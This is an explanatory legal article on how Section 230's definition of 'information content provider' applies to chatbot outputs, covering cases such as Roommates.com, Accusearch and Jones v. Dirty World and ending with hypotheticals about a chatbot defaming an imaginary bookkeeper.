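# How Section 230's definition of "information content provider" applies to generative AI outputs

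## What does Section 230 protect, and who is an "information content provider"?

Section 230 is a United States federal law that protects online services from lawsuits over information that somebody else provided. Congress enacted it in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. If a member of a web forum posts a lie about a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the member but generally not the forum. Many courts call this protection "immunity". It does not apply where the service is itself an "information content provider", a term the statute defines. This limit is important for generative AI, which is software that writes text or makes images on request. When a chatbot writes a false accusation, no user has posted it, so a court has to decide whether the words came from the company that runs the chatbot or from someone else.

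### The wording

Section 230 appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Its main protection is a single sentence, subsection (c)(1). Under that sentence, a court may not treat a company or person that runs or uses an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider".

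Subsection (f)(3) contains the definition. A "person or entity" is an information content provider if it is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of online information.

Section 230 protects a website only for material from "another" information content provider, so a newspaper is protected for readers' comments on its website but not for articles its reporters write. A user who co-writes a text with a website is still "another" provider, so on a very literal reading the website might keep its protection. Kozinski (2008) rejected that reading for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states, in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, a case about a website that matched people with roommates. Under the ruling, a service that is itself a content provider of the disputed material has no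 protection, even if users helped write it.

"Person or entity" covers individuals, companies and other organizations. A computer program is not a legal person, so when software writes text, the natural question is which person or company is responsible for it.

Congress defined four terms in subsection (f), but not "responsible", "creation" or "development". In ordinary use, "responsible" covers more than writing. For example, a company is responsible for a product description that an employee or a commissioned freelancer wrote.

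"In whole or in part" means that partial responsibility is enough, and the text sets no minimum. Taken alone, that could be harsh on websites, since a forum moderator who shortens a post is arguably partly responsible for it.

The main question is then what "creation or development" means. The two words are alternatives, and Kozinski argued that "development" must cover something "creation" does not, or Congress would have had no reason to include it. But he also warned that "develop" in its broadest sense could cover almost anything a website does with content, including what an ordinary search engine does, which would leave nothing of the protection. Many courts now use the "material contribution" test to avoid both problems. Under that test, a service develops content only if it contributes materially to what makes the content allegedly unlawful.

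### The three requirements

Courts divide the sentence in (c)(1) into three requirements. The usual formula comes from *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, a 2009 decision of the Ninth Circuit that appears in Open Casebook's *OIL Casebook Topic VII*. A defendant has the protection if:

- it is a provider or user of an interactive computer service;
- the plaintiff's claim treats it as a publisher or speaker; and
- the information came from another information content provider.

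A defendant has to meet all of them, and usually tries to do so in a motion to dismiss. This motion asks the court to end the case at the start, and the court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true when deciding it.

Parties seldom dispute whether the defendant runs an interactive computer service. The statutory definition covers any service, system or "access software provider" that gives multiple users access to a server. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), courts have applied this definition to Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist, to broadband and web-hosting companies, and to libraries and employers that provide computer access. Access software includes tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". A chatbot that people reach through a company's servers seems to fit the definition easily, but that doesn't settle who made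 the content.

The main question in *Barnes* was whether the claim treated Yahoo as a publisher. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted profiles of her on Yahoo, with nude photographs and her work telephone number, and strangers began to call and visit her office. A Yahoo director told her that the company would take care of it. She sued after hearing nothing more for about two months. She first claimed that Yahoo had undertaken to remove the profiles and had done so negligently. The court held that the label on the claim did not matter. Section 230 barred it because removing other people's material, or failing to remove it, is what a publisher does. She also claimed that Yahoo had broken a promise, and the court reasoned that this duty came from the promise, not from publishing.

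Nobody in *Barnes* disputed that the former boyfriend had provided the profiles. With generative AI, that is the requirement in doubt.

The Ninth Circuit still uses this three-part test. It did so in April in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a suit about Facebook content and Myanmar, and in August in *Doe v. WebGroup Czech Republic* (2026), an unpublished ruling that is not precedent. In *WebGroup*, a victim of child sex trafficking had sued the operators of pornography sites over videos of her abuse. Both sides agreed that the operators provided an interactive computer service. The court held that her claim treated them as publishers because it would have obliged them to monitor and remove videos that other people had posted. It also found that the sites' tags, search functions and recommendation algorithms were "neutral tools" that treated the unlawful videos like any others and did not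 make the operators their developers. It affirmed the dismissal. One judge dissented in part because he would have applied a separate exception for sex trafficking, but he agreed that the claims otherwise fell within Section 230.

### One company, two roles

Whether a company is an information content provider depends on the specific material at issue. Kozinski explained in 2008 that a website operator can be only a service provider for material that third parties created entirely, but also a content provider for material that it created or helped to develop. Section 230 can therefore protect a site for only some of the material on a page.

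Suppose a forum member writes, "I think my dentist reuses needles." The forum's staff put the post on the front page and add the caption "Local dentist convicted of reusing needles." The dentist was never convicted. Section 230 bars her from suing the forum over the member's sentence, because that sentence is third-party content, but it doesn't protect the forum if she sues over the caption, because the forum's own staff wrote it. This is true even though the two texts appear on the same page and the post prompted the caption.

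A current example comes from the social network X, where users ask the built-in chatbot Grok whether a war video is genuine. In *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, Villanueva (2026) separates the user's video from Grok's answer. X's case for protection is strongest when the claim concerns a video that a user made elsewhere and posted, but Grok's answer may be separate information that the platform generated. Villanueva draws on a decision of another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, which he reads as requiring courts to apply the statute claim by claim and information by information. The forum's caption is an easier case because human employees wrote it, but whether a chatbot's answer belongs to the company in the same way is contested.

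### Why Congress acted in 1996

Two defamation cases from New York had left online services with a perverse incentive. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a publication that it carried but had no opportunity to review before it was posted. The court treated CompuServe as a distributor, like a bookseller or newsstand, which is liable under defamation law only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamatory statement.

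*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) reached the opposite result. A user of Prodigy's message boards had accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy had not written the message, but it ran automatic screening software and had "Board Leaders" who removed messages that broke its guidelines (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The state court treated this as editorial control and held Prodigy to the standard of a publisher, which is liable even without specific knowledge of the statement. Prodigy received more than 60,000 messages a day and argued that it could not review each one by hand.

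A service that moderated its boards thus became liable for whatever it missed, a liability it could avoid by not moderating. Congress wanted services to moderate, and the conference report on the 1996 act lists overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the section's specific purposes. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the first major decision on the section, the Fourth Circuit found that Congress also meant to keep services from severely restricting what people could post, as they might if they faced a lawsuit over every message.

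Kozinski concluded from this history that Congress meant to protect the removal of users' content and not the creation of content. That gives some support to the argument that Section 230 does not protect AI companies, since neither CompuServe nor Prodigy had written the statements in dispute. But it is not decisive, because the Ninth Circuit warned in *Barnes* that a law's scope often differs from its origin and that the wording controls. Congress has amended Section 230 twice, in 1998 to require notices about parental controls and in 2018 to add the sex-trafficking exception, and did not change the definition's wording either time.

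### Losing the protection does not make a company liable

Section 230 is a defense and does not itself create liability. If a court finds that a company was the content provider, the defense fails, but the plaintiff must still prove the underlying claim. For defamation, the plaintiff must generally show that the company communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, with the degree of fault the law requires. Fraud and negligence have different elements, and the company may also have other defenses, such as the First Amendment.

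The roommate website is the best example. In 2008 it lost its Section 230 protection for requiring users to answer questions about sex, sexual orientation and children, and for matching people on their answers. The trial court then found that it had violated federal and California housing discrimination law, and awarded the plaintiffs nearly $495,000 in attorney's fees. The company won when the case returned to the Ninth Circuit. *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommate.com, LLC* (Kozinski, 2012) held that the housing laws do not apply to choosing a roommate, so helping people choose one was not unlawful. The court also threw out the fee award.

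Still, the company had spent those years in court. Section 230 is valuable to defendants largely because it can end a case before the expensive stages begin. Without it, a company may spend a lot on legal fees even if it wins.

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law or intellectual property law, no matter who made the content, so it gives an AI company no defense to a federal copyright claim. Subsection (c)(2) separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The *Barnes* court noted that even a service that helped develop the content can use this protection, but it covers restricting access to material, so it is of little use to a company whose chatbot has published a falsehood.

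### How a language model produces an output

Several parties contribute to a chatbot's answer, and lawyers and commentators have proposed each contribution as the true source of the content. Developers first train a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on enormous amounts of existing text, much of it from the internet and most of it written by people outside the company. The model learns statistical patterns from this text, and the developers usually train it further on examples of the answers they want. When someone uses the product, the company typically places its own instructions (a "system prompt") before the conversation to set the chatbot's tone, task and limits. Users normally do not see these instructions. The user then adds a prompt, and some products also search the web and give the model the pages they find. From all this, the model calculates which word or part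 of a word is likely to come next; the software selects one, adds it to the answer and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that a small change in the prompt can change the output, and that the same prompt can produce different outputs. The result may repeat a passage that someone else wrote, combine several sources, or contain a "hallucination", such as an accusation that appears in none of the sources.

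## When does a service help to "develop" someone else's content?

A company can become an information content provider by creating information or by developing it. Creation is usually easier to recognize. If a forum's employee writes a caption, for example, the forum created the caption. Development is harder to recognize because the words or data come from someone else, and a court has to decide whether the company did enough with them to share responsibility. The leading case is *Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit decided en banc in 2008, with eleven judges instead of the usual three.

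### What the roommate website did

Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one, and carried about 150,000 active listings. Two fair housing groups sued the company, arguing that it was in effect a housing broker doing online what brokers may not do in person. Judge Kozinski examined the website's functions separately and reached different results for different functions.

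In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the company for its registration questions. Before they could search or post listings, subscribers had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children. The company had written the questions and the possible answers, so it was the content provider for them. The dissenting judges accepted this too.

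The profile pages were more difficult. Subscribers picked answers from drop-down menus, and the site assembled them into a page for other subscribers to read. The company argued that the information therefore came from the subscribers. Kozinski agreed that they were content providers but held that the company was one too, because it had made answering a condition of using the site and had limited the choices. He compared it to a real estate broker who says, "Tell me whether you're Jewish or you can find yourself another broker." The company also argued that each subscriber took the last step before publication. Kozinski replied that pushing the last button before a film appears on the screen does not make a projectionist its sole producer.

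The site used the same answers to filter the listings a person saw in searches and emails. For example, a gay man would not get an email about a room whose owner accepted only straight men. The housing groups alleged that hiding listings was itself unlawful, as it would be for a broker. The company had chosen the criteria and built the systems around them, so it had no protection here either.

Registration ended with a blank box labeled "Additional Comments". Some subscribers typed openly discriminatory comments there, including one who was "NOT looking for black muslims". The company kept its protection for these comments because it published them as written and had not told anyone what to put in the box. The housing groups argued that the earlier questions had implied that discriminatory preferences were welcome. Kozinski thought this encouragement "extremely weak, if it exists at all".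 He added that courts should resolve close cases in favor of protection, since websites would otherwise have to fight expensive lawsuits over what they had supposedly implied.

The company therefore lost protection for the answers users chose from its menus but kept it for the most offensive text on the site, because protection depended on the company's own part in producing the discriminatory statement.

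### The material contribution test

To explain these results, Kozinski had to define "development" narrowly enough to preserve the protection, but without giving it the same meaning as "creation". Under his definition, a website counts as a developer of unlawful material if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". Adding to the content in some general way is not enough.

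Kozinski and the dissent took different definitions of "development" from the same dictionary page. The dissent chose gradual growth through progressive changes, and Kozinski chose "making usable or available". He also cited Wikipedia's entry on web content development, which included gathering, organizing and editing. The dissent answered that organizing and editing are what Section 230 lets websites do. Both sides had a point, and the material contribution test is better understood as a compromise between the statute's words and its purpose than as a dictionary definition.

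The court also changed the statute's wording. The definition concerns responsibility for "information", which Kozinski paraphrased as "the offending content". This narrows the definition considerably, because almost every website has some responsibility for the information on its pages, if only for the layout and headings, but far fewer have any responsibility for the part that breaks the law.

Kozinski used the test to interpret "development", not "creation". He treated a website as the content provider for anything it creates itself, without first asking whether the site contributed to the illegality. The distinction seldom matters on a message board, where users write the posts, but it could matter a great deal for a chatbot.

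### Neutral tools and edits

The opinion gives several hypothetical examples of what counts. Even if someone breaks the law by typing "white roommate" into an ordinary search engine, the search engine has not contributed to the illegality, because it provides a neutral tool and the user supplied the word "white". A neutral tool is a feature that people can use for lawful or unlawful ends and that does not itself add or require the unlawful element. Similarly, a housing website would keep its protection if it let people filter their emails by their own criteria, even if some of them excluded a race, as long as the site did not require discriminatory criteria.

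The same principle applies to editing. A website operator can correct a user's spelling, remove obscenities or shorten a post without becoming responsible for a libel that was already in it. But if a user writes that a named person "did not steal the artwork" and the operator deletes "not", the edit creates the accusation, even though the user wrote every remaining word. Kozinski considered such an operator directly involved in the illegality and so not protected. The amount of text a company contributes is therefore a poor guide to whether its contribution is material.

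The artwork example resembles *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which a newsletter editor published an emailed tip that falsely described some artwork as stolen. The editor's minor changes did not affect his protection, but it was unclear whether the tipster had meant the email for publication. If not, Kozinski explained, the editor himself had decided to publish it and so contributed materially to its unlawful spread. A website is therefore safer when it chooses among posts people have submitted than when it publishes material nobody offered to it.

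In *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com* (2003), a prankster created a fake profile of an actress on a dating site, partly by choosing from the site's menus. Like the roommate website, the dating site used multiple-choice questions and matched people on their answers. Kozinski still thought it deserved protection because its questions were neutral with respect to the libel and did not prompt anyone to lie about an actress. The roommate website, by contrast, asked users for the very preferences that the housing groups alleged to be illegal.

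### The dissent, and what happened in 2012

Judge M. Margaret McKeown, joined by two colleagues, would have protected the profiles, the search system and the emails as well. Her main objection was that the definition of "information content provider" does not mention unlawfulness. She argued that a court should decide whether the protection applies before it considers whether anyone broke the law, because a defendant needs protection only when its content may be unlawful. In her view, the majority's test reverses that order.

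She also thought the test could not distinguish between features that work identically. Menus for gender and location both present a prompt and a list of options. If one develops information, so does the other, and millions of websites use such menus. Defamation posed an even greater problem, because a false statement is not defamatory until someone communicates it to a third person. A forum that merely publishes a user's lie therefore supplies something the claim requires. Read literally, "material contribution" could remove protection in the kind of case that led Congress to pass Section 230.

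Her best textual argument came from Section 230's definition of "access software provider," which is one kind of interactive computer service. Congress defined the term to include services that filter, choose, analyze, search and organize content. She inferred that Congress regarded these as the normal activities of the services it was protecting. The roommate website sorted and matched its users' answers, activities that closely resemble those in the definition.

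Kozinski answered that his test does not require a court to find anyone liable, only to ask whether the defendant contributed to what the plaintiff claims was illegal. He also pointed out that McKeown's narrow definition of "development" covered nothing that "creation" did not. His reply is strong on the text, and the federal appeals courts in the later cases below adopted versions of his test. His reply is less convincing on her practical concern, since a company can lose its protection for contributing to something that turns out to be legal.

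The roommate website won in 2012 because the housing laws do not cover the choice of a roommate. The Ninth Circuit read "dwelling" in the federal Fair Housing Act as an independent living unit, so the act would "stop [...] at the front door". The company had therefore lost its Section 230 protection in 2008 over allegedly illegal conduct that turned out to be legal. The 2012 ruling did not overrule the material contribution test, which works from allegations, but it supports McKeown's complaint that the majority had written as if the discrimination claim were already proven.

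### Asking for something unlawful

The year after *Roommates.com*, the Tenth Circuit had to decide whether a company could "develop" information that already existed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued the company that ran Abika.com, a website that sold people's private telephone records. Customers ordered the records through the site, and the company paid outside researchers to get them. The company argued that the records came from the telephone carriers and that it had made nothing new.

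In *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc*, Hartz (2009) rejected Accusearch's Section 230 defense. He traced "develop" to an Old French word for unwrapping. Just as a photographer develops an image already latent on film, Accusearch developed confidential records by turning them into something the public could buy. This is probably the clearest account of how "develop" differs from "create". To create is to make something new, while to develop can mean to expose or make usable what someone else made.

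On its own, that meaning would cover nearly every website. Hartz limited it through the word "responsible", which here suggests blame. We would not ordinarily call the builder of a highway responsible for a bank robber's escape along it. He concluded that a service is responsible for developing offensive content only if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content". Accusearch had paid for records that it knew the law kept confidential, so it was far from neutral.

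A service does not help to develop content merely by asking for it. In an earlier Tenth Circuit case, *Ben Ezra, Weinstein, & Co. v. America Online*, AOL had bought stock quotations from a vendor, and some of them were wrong. AOL kept its protection because it had not asked for the errors and had even emailed the vendor to have them corrected. Accusearch, by contrast, had specifically ordered the confidential records, and those records were themselves the problem.

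Judge Timothy Tymkovich agreed that Accusearch should lose but disagreed with the reasoning. He worried that protection would now depend on a company's motives for acquiring information, so that only good-faith buyers would be protected. He would have held that Section 230 did not apply because the FTC was suing over how Accusearch ran its business, without interpreting "development."

### Choosing and commenting on a post

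*Jones v. Dirty World* tested whether a website helps to develop users' content by encouraging it. Nik Richie ran TheDirty.com, a gossip website where anonymous users submitted material about mostly private people. He chose which submissions to publish and added his own remarks. In 2009 the site published posts alleging that Sarah Jones, a Kentucky high school teacher and Cincinnati Bengals cheerleader, had slept with many of the team's players and had sexually transmitted infections. Richie added a crude joke about high school teachers and, according to Justia's *Jones v. Dirty World Entm't* (2014), declined her request to take a post down.

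Jones sued Richie and his company for defamation. After a mistrial, a second jury awarded her $38,000 in compensatory and $300,000 in punitive damages. The trial court had refused to apply Section 230. It held that a website owner who intentionally encourages unlawful posts and adds comments "ratifying or adopting" them becomes their creator or developer, as quoted in the Business Technology Law Blog.

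The rule has some intuitive appeal, because Richie seems much more blameworthy than the operator of an ordinary message board. He had handpicked the posts, mocked the woman they described and kept them online. But the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, threw out the verdict in *Jones v. Dirty World Entm't Recordings* (2014). The court had not previously decided when a website becomes a content provider. It adopted the material contribution test, asking whether Richie was responsible for what made the posts defamatory.

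The Sixth Circuit held that the operator of thedirty.com did not help develop his users' posts. Anonymous users had made the accusations, which would have been just as false and damaging without his selection or his jokes. In the passages that Techdirt (2014) reproduces, the court reasoned that an operator cannot become responsible for another person's statement "by commenting on that statement post hoc". Refusing to remove a post did not count as a material contribution either. Brown explains in *Sixth Circuit holds thedirty.com entitled to Section 230 immunity* that the submission form was neutral because it asked for content in general terms and did not require anything unlawful.

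Holland & Knight (2014) note two other facts that helped Richie. He did not pay people for unlawful posts, and Jones had not claimed that his own remarks were defamatory. Section 230 would not have protected those remarks, because he wrote them.

The Sixth Circuit also rejected encouragement as a measure of development. This is hard to reconcile with *Accusearch*, which uses "specifically encourages" as its test. Even Kozinski had told website operators they would be safe if they did not encourage or require illegal content. The cases' results are easier to reconcile than their language. Accusearch ordered and paid for particular records that were unlawful to disclose. Richie invited gossip, which may be true or false, and users supplied the alleged lies. Still, a website that openly asks for unlawful posts without requiring or paying for them could plausibly win in one circuit and lose in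 another.

### Working with the people who make the content

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, applied the test more recently in *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). EZ Lynk sells a device that plugs into a vehicle and, with a phone app and an online service, lets the owner install software called "tunes", which outside technicians write. Many are "delete tunes", which can disable the vehicle's emissions controls. The government sued EZ Lynk under the Clean Air Act for selling a device that defeats those controls.

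The trial court dismissed the claim because third parties had created the delete tunes and EZ Lynk only made them available. The Second Circuit disagreed. It holds that a defendant develops third-party content only if it "directly and 'materially'" contributed to what made the content unlawful, and it found that the government's allegations could meet this standard. EZ Lynk had allegedly worked with one maker of delete tunes about two years before the product's launch and with another before it went on sale to the public. The first maker also helped run EZ Lynk's Facebook group, where it helped drivers install its delete tunes. The court inferred from this that EZ Lynk had deliberately courted such makers and was not a neutral intermediary.

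EZ Lynk also gave technicians free software for writing tunes, but the court did not rely on that fact. This makes sense under *Roommates.com*, since a technician could also use the software to write lawful tunes. EZ Lynk's alleged collaboration with known makers of delete tunes distinguished it from an ordinary app store.

Even so, this is a broad reading of "material contribution". The government did not allege that EZ Lynk wrote any of the code that disables emissions controls, and the court relied heavily on allegations of recruitment and encouragement, which the Sixth Circuit might have treated as insufficient. The ruling is also provisional because it came on a motion to dismiss, and the court noted that later evidence could refute the allegations. *Jones*, by contrast, reached the appeals court after a trial.

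### How to apply the test

A court using the material contribution test has to take two steps in order:

1. Identify the element that allegedly makes the material unlawful. In a defamation case this is normally the false and damaging statement, and in *Accusearch* it was the disclosure of confidential records.
2. Ask who supplied that element. A company contributes materially if, for example, it requires the element from users, pays for it knowing what it is, or edits it into a text. Providing a neutral tool or choosing among users' submissions is generally not enough.

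Suppose a customer falsely claims on a review site that a restaurant has rats in its kitchen, and the restaurant sues the site for defamation. Section 230 protects the site because the customer supplied the claim that makes the review unlawful, even though the site provided the text box, put the review at the top of the page and emailed it to people nearby. The site would probably lose that protection if it made every reviewer choose a hygiene violation from a menu with no "none" option, because even satisfied customers would then have to make an accusation.

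The order of the steps matters because the same feature can be neutral under one law and not under another. Kozinski gave the example of a dating site that requires users to state their sex, race and religion and lets them search by those categories. Its menus closely resemble those of the roommate website, but it keeps its protection because people may legally choose whom they date on any of these grounds.

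## Is an AI output the company's own content or someone else's?

Courts developed the material contribution test for websites whose users had written the disputed words. With a chatbot, the company's own software generates the words, so a court might ask whether the company created the text before asking whether it helped to "develop" it. Lawyers disagree about the answer, mostly because they disagree about whether the contribution that matters is the prompt, the training data or the model.

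### The case against protection

The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in detail against protection in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). He also posted a draft of the relevant part on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy as *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. Section 230 protects a blogger who reposts a defamatory text that someone else put online. Volokh argues that it doesn't protect a blogger who writes a new defamatory post, even if he copied each word from a different web page, because he assembled the accusation himself. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't protect a company whose model turns text containing no accusation into an accusation. The model's reliance on other people's writing for its vocabulary and patterns doesn't change this, because every human author relies on it too.

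On this view, the company loses under either half of the definition. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress and takes no side, noted in 2023 that a court could find that the company created the output and not reach the "neutral tools" question. If the court does apply the material contribution test, the false accusation makes the output unlawful, and the model supplied that accusation.

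A user who types "Tell me about my landlord" contributes something to the answer, but the company is a content provider too, because being responsible "in part" is enough, as it was for the roommate website's profiles.

The issue came up at the Supreme Court's oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a 2023 case about YouTube's video recommendations. According to the Court's transcript, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that "artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today", and that such content goes beyond choosing or digesting and "is not protected". Nover, in *Section 230 won't be a savior for Generative AI*, takes this to suggest that chatbots fall outside the law. But Gorsuch went on, "let's assume that's right", so the remark was a premise for a question about YouTube, and the Court resolved the case without interpreting Section 230. His reasoning is more useful than his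 apparent conclusion, because a program can follow neutral rules and still generate new content, so calling it neutral doesn't settle whose content it is.

Section 230's two authors also think that it does not protect AI companies. Wyden and Cox (2023), in *The authors of Section 230*, wrote that applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content". Wyden, now a senator, took the same position in February 2026 at an event reported in SiliconANGLE's *Internet under fire* (2026). Courts give little weight to what a member of Congress says about a law decades after the vote, and Congress voted on this text in 1996. Cox is a director of NetChoice, a technology trade group, though here he argues against what seems to be its members' interest.

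There is also a policy argument against protecting AI companies. When a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can at least in theory sue the user. Volokh points out that if an AI company were protected from liability for a libel its model invented, the victim could sue nobody. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, calls this an "accountability vacuum" and adds that readers are likely to trust an accusation that appears under Google's or OpenAI's name. She has an interest in the question because she represents the activist Robby Starbuck in a defamation suit against Google. Section 230 already leaves some victims with no practical remedy, for example when nobody can trace an anonymous poster. But that poster is still a responsible author, while a libel invented by a model may have none apart from the company.

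### The case for protection

Jess Miers, then at the technology industry trade group Chamber of Progress, made the best-known early case for protection in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She argued that everything of substance in an output comes from people outside the company, because the model writes only in response to a user's prompt and draws on patterns in text that others published. In her account, the company adds a method for combining the two, and that method is the same whether or not the output is defamatory. Miers compared ChatGPT to the roommate website's blank comments box, because the service doesn't ask users for unlawful prompts and OpenAI's safeguards block some of them.

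Replying to a reader below the article, she said that her point about remixed training data was not her strongest. She gave more weight to her argument that the prompt makes the user the original content provider. She left open what would happen once an AI acts without a prompt.

The neutral tool argument has support in case law. The Second Circuit held that Facebook did not develop users' posts by matching them to other users with an algorithm that applied the same objective factors to any content. The Congressional Research Service reports that some scholars would extend this reasoning to language models, which apply the same next-word calculation to every subject. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), expects courts to apply the protection as broadly as they can. The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, is more cautious and accepts in its journal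 that a model can contribute materially to unlawful speech, but only in narrow cases.

Defenders also have a textual argument, based on the definition of "access software provider" in subsection (f)(4), which McKeown cited in her *Roommates.com* dissent. The definition covers tools that "digest" content or "organize, reorganize, or translate" it. Summarizing an article is arguably digesting it, and rewriting a paragraph in plainer English is close to translating it. In the *Gonzalez* argument, Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned against reading the statute so that the activities that make a website an interactive computer service also remove its protection. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Eric Schnapper, replied that the list covers only software providers, and that YouTube was a different kind of service. That reply would be harder to make against a company whose product is software that processes text.

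But (f)(4) helps decide who may claim the protection, and the company must still show that the information came from another provider. The list also doesn't include verbs such as "write" or "compose". The argument is therefore fairly strong for a faithful summary but weak for a hallucination, because there was no content for the model to digest.

The closest precedents concern search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man searched for his own name on Google and found a snippet suggesting he had been involved in a case of indecency with a child. A Texas court document had listed his unrelated case directly after the indecency case, and Google's excerpt ran the two together. The Sixth Circuit held that Google's automated changes, such as removing spaces and altering the font, did not contribute materially to the alleged defamation. This ruling favors AI companies because no human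 author had accused him of anything, and the false suggestion arose only from Google's excerpt. Two federal trial courts have also protected autocomplete, reasoning that a suggested search term shows only that other people have connected a name with that term.

In *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019), legitimate locksmiths sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo for showing scam locksmiths on their maps. The scammers had given false or vague locations, which the search engines converted into pins. The plaintiffs argued that a pin was new content, at least where the scammer had named only a general area and the software had picked the spot. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. disagreed, because the pins derived from the scammers' information and the software treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike. In *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, Ryan (2024) cites the case for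 the rule that Google is generally not liable for retrieving and displaying content it did not create, but he expects courts to deny protection to AI systems that materially contribute to content.

Miers also argued that, without protection, small developers would have to guard against every prompt that might produce something unlawful, and hostile users could deliberately prompt a model to produce libels about themselves and then sue. The first concern is serious, but the second is weaker for defamation, because a person who extracts a libel about himself and shows it to nobody generally has no claim.

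Miers, now a law professor, has since changed her mind about the law. In Elizabeth Nolan Brown's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), she says that chatbots express their developers' editorial choices, which makes the companies "at least partial 'creators'" and puts them outside Section 230. She still opposes a blanket exclusion for AI. At the February 2026 event, she warned that it would also remove protection when AI ranks posts, curates other people's databases or edits without changing the meaning.

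### When processing other people's data makes something new

*Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022) is the main precedent on the other side, and Miers conceded in 2023 that it could be a problem for AI companies. Public Data collected court and other public records and turned them into background reports. The plaintiffs alleged that the company replaced the original criminal charges with its own summaries and left out how the cases had ended, which made the reports misleading. As Villanueva summarizes the ruling, the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar claims over inaccuracies that the company's own processing had allegedly produced.

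In 2025 a federal trial court in California reached a similar result in *Riganian v. LiveRamp*. The plaintiffs alleged that LiveRamp, a data broker, had gathered scattered information about them into "identity profiles" for sale. The court held that LiveRamp was the content provider of those profiles, though the ruling doesn't bind other courts. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman criticizes the court for saying that a company loses protection when it "shapes" content. Goldman has a point, because a site that shortens a post has shaped it, and *Roommates.com* protects that kind of editing. The result is easier to defend than the wording, because the alleged privacy violation lay in the profiles LiveRamp compiled.

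Neither case involved generative AI, but together they contradict the claim that content made from third-party data is always third-party content. They are also mostly compatible with the search engine cases, because Google's pins passed on the scammers' false locations, while Public Data's summaries allegedly made accurate records misleading. *O'Kroley* is harder to reconcile, because Google's excerpt did help to create the false impression. The best explanation for that decision is probably that Google had only cut and reproduced existing text.

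The Congressional Research Service reached no overall conclusion. It thought a court might compare a chatbot to a search engine or to the company that sold telephone records in *Accusearch*, depending on how the product made the output and what the plaintiff said was illegal. It quoted *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2024), which places AI products on "something like a spectrum" from retrieval to creation. It seems right to judge each output separately, since a chatbot can retrieve one sentence and invent the next.

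### One accusation in five outputs

Ana Ruiz, an imaginary bookkeeper who has never stolen anything, sues the company that runs a chatbot after it produces text calling her a thief. The answers below are predictions based on cases about websites. "Firm" means that most of the arguments above lead to the same result.

| How the accusation arose | Who supplied it | Is the company protected? |
|---|---|---|
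| The chatbot quotes a blog post word for word | The blogger | Yes (firm) |
| The chatbot polishes the user's own accusation | The user | Probably (disputed) |
| The chatbot summarizes an article that says a court cleared her, and reports a conviction | The company's model | No (firm) |
| The user asks where she works, and the chatbot invents a conviction | The company's model | No (firm) |
| The user asks for a false story about her, and the chatbot writes one | The user and the model | Unclear (disputed) |

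A search engine would show the same quotation. *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), from EFF, a digital rights group that supports the law, says the protection applies when an AI tool only aggregates existing information, even if that information is defamatory. The result could change if the chatbot vouched for the blog by adding "Reliable sources confirm this," which is a new statement, like the forum's caption about the dentist.

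In the second case, the user types that Ruiz "robbed her boss blind" and asks the chatbot to make it sound more professional. It returns "Ms. Ruiz misappropriated company funds." Under the material contribution test, this resembles correcting a user's spelling, because the user's sentence was already libelous. But a court that treats every newly composed sentence as the company's creation would deny the company protection. Under either approach, any added detail, such as "over several years", would be the model's contribution.

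The false summary reverses the meaning of its source, as the operator in Kozinski's artwork example did by deleting "not". The company would cite *O'Kroley*, but Google had excerpted a document in that case, while this chatbot wrote a sentence that contradicts its source. *Henderson* is much closer to these facts. Even Volokh accepts, however, that Section 230 may still protect a company when the summary is accurate.

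The invented conviction is the clearest case. The user asked only where Ruiz works, and no source contains an accusation against her. To protect the company, a court would have to hold that the user is solely responsible for the statement that she is a criminal.

The requested story is the hardest case. If the user asks for a news report saying that Ruiz stole from her employer, the user has supplied the accusation, and the model adds a sum, a date and perhaps a remark from the judge. A court might protect the company from liability for the accusation but not for the details, at least if the details do separate harm. If the user asks only for "a scandal about Ana Ruiz", the model chooses the crime, so the company has a larger share in creating the content. Brown quotes Miers as saying that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards.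 That may be fair, but the definition doesn't mention safeguards. They are more relevant to whether the company was at fault, which comes up only if the Section 230 defense fails.

### Which company is the defendant?

So far one company has built the model and run the chatbot. Often they are different companies, and each may have a different defense.

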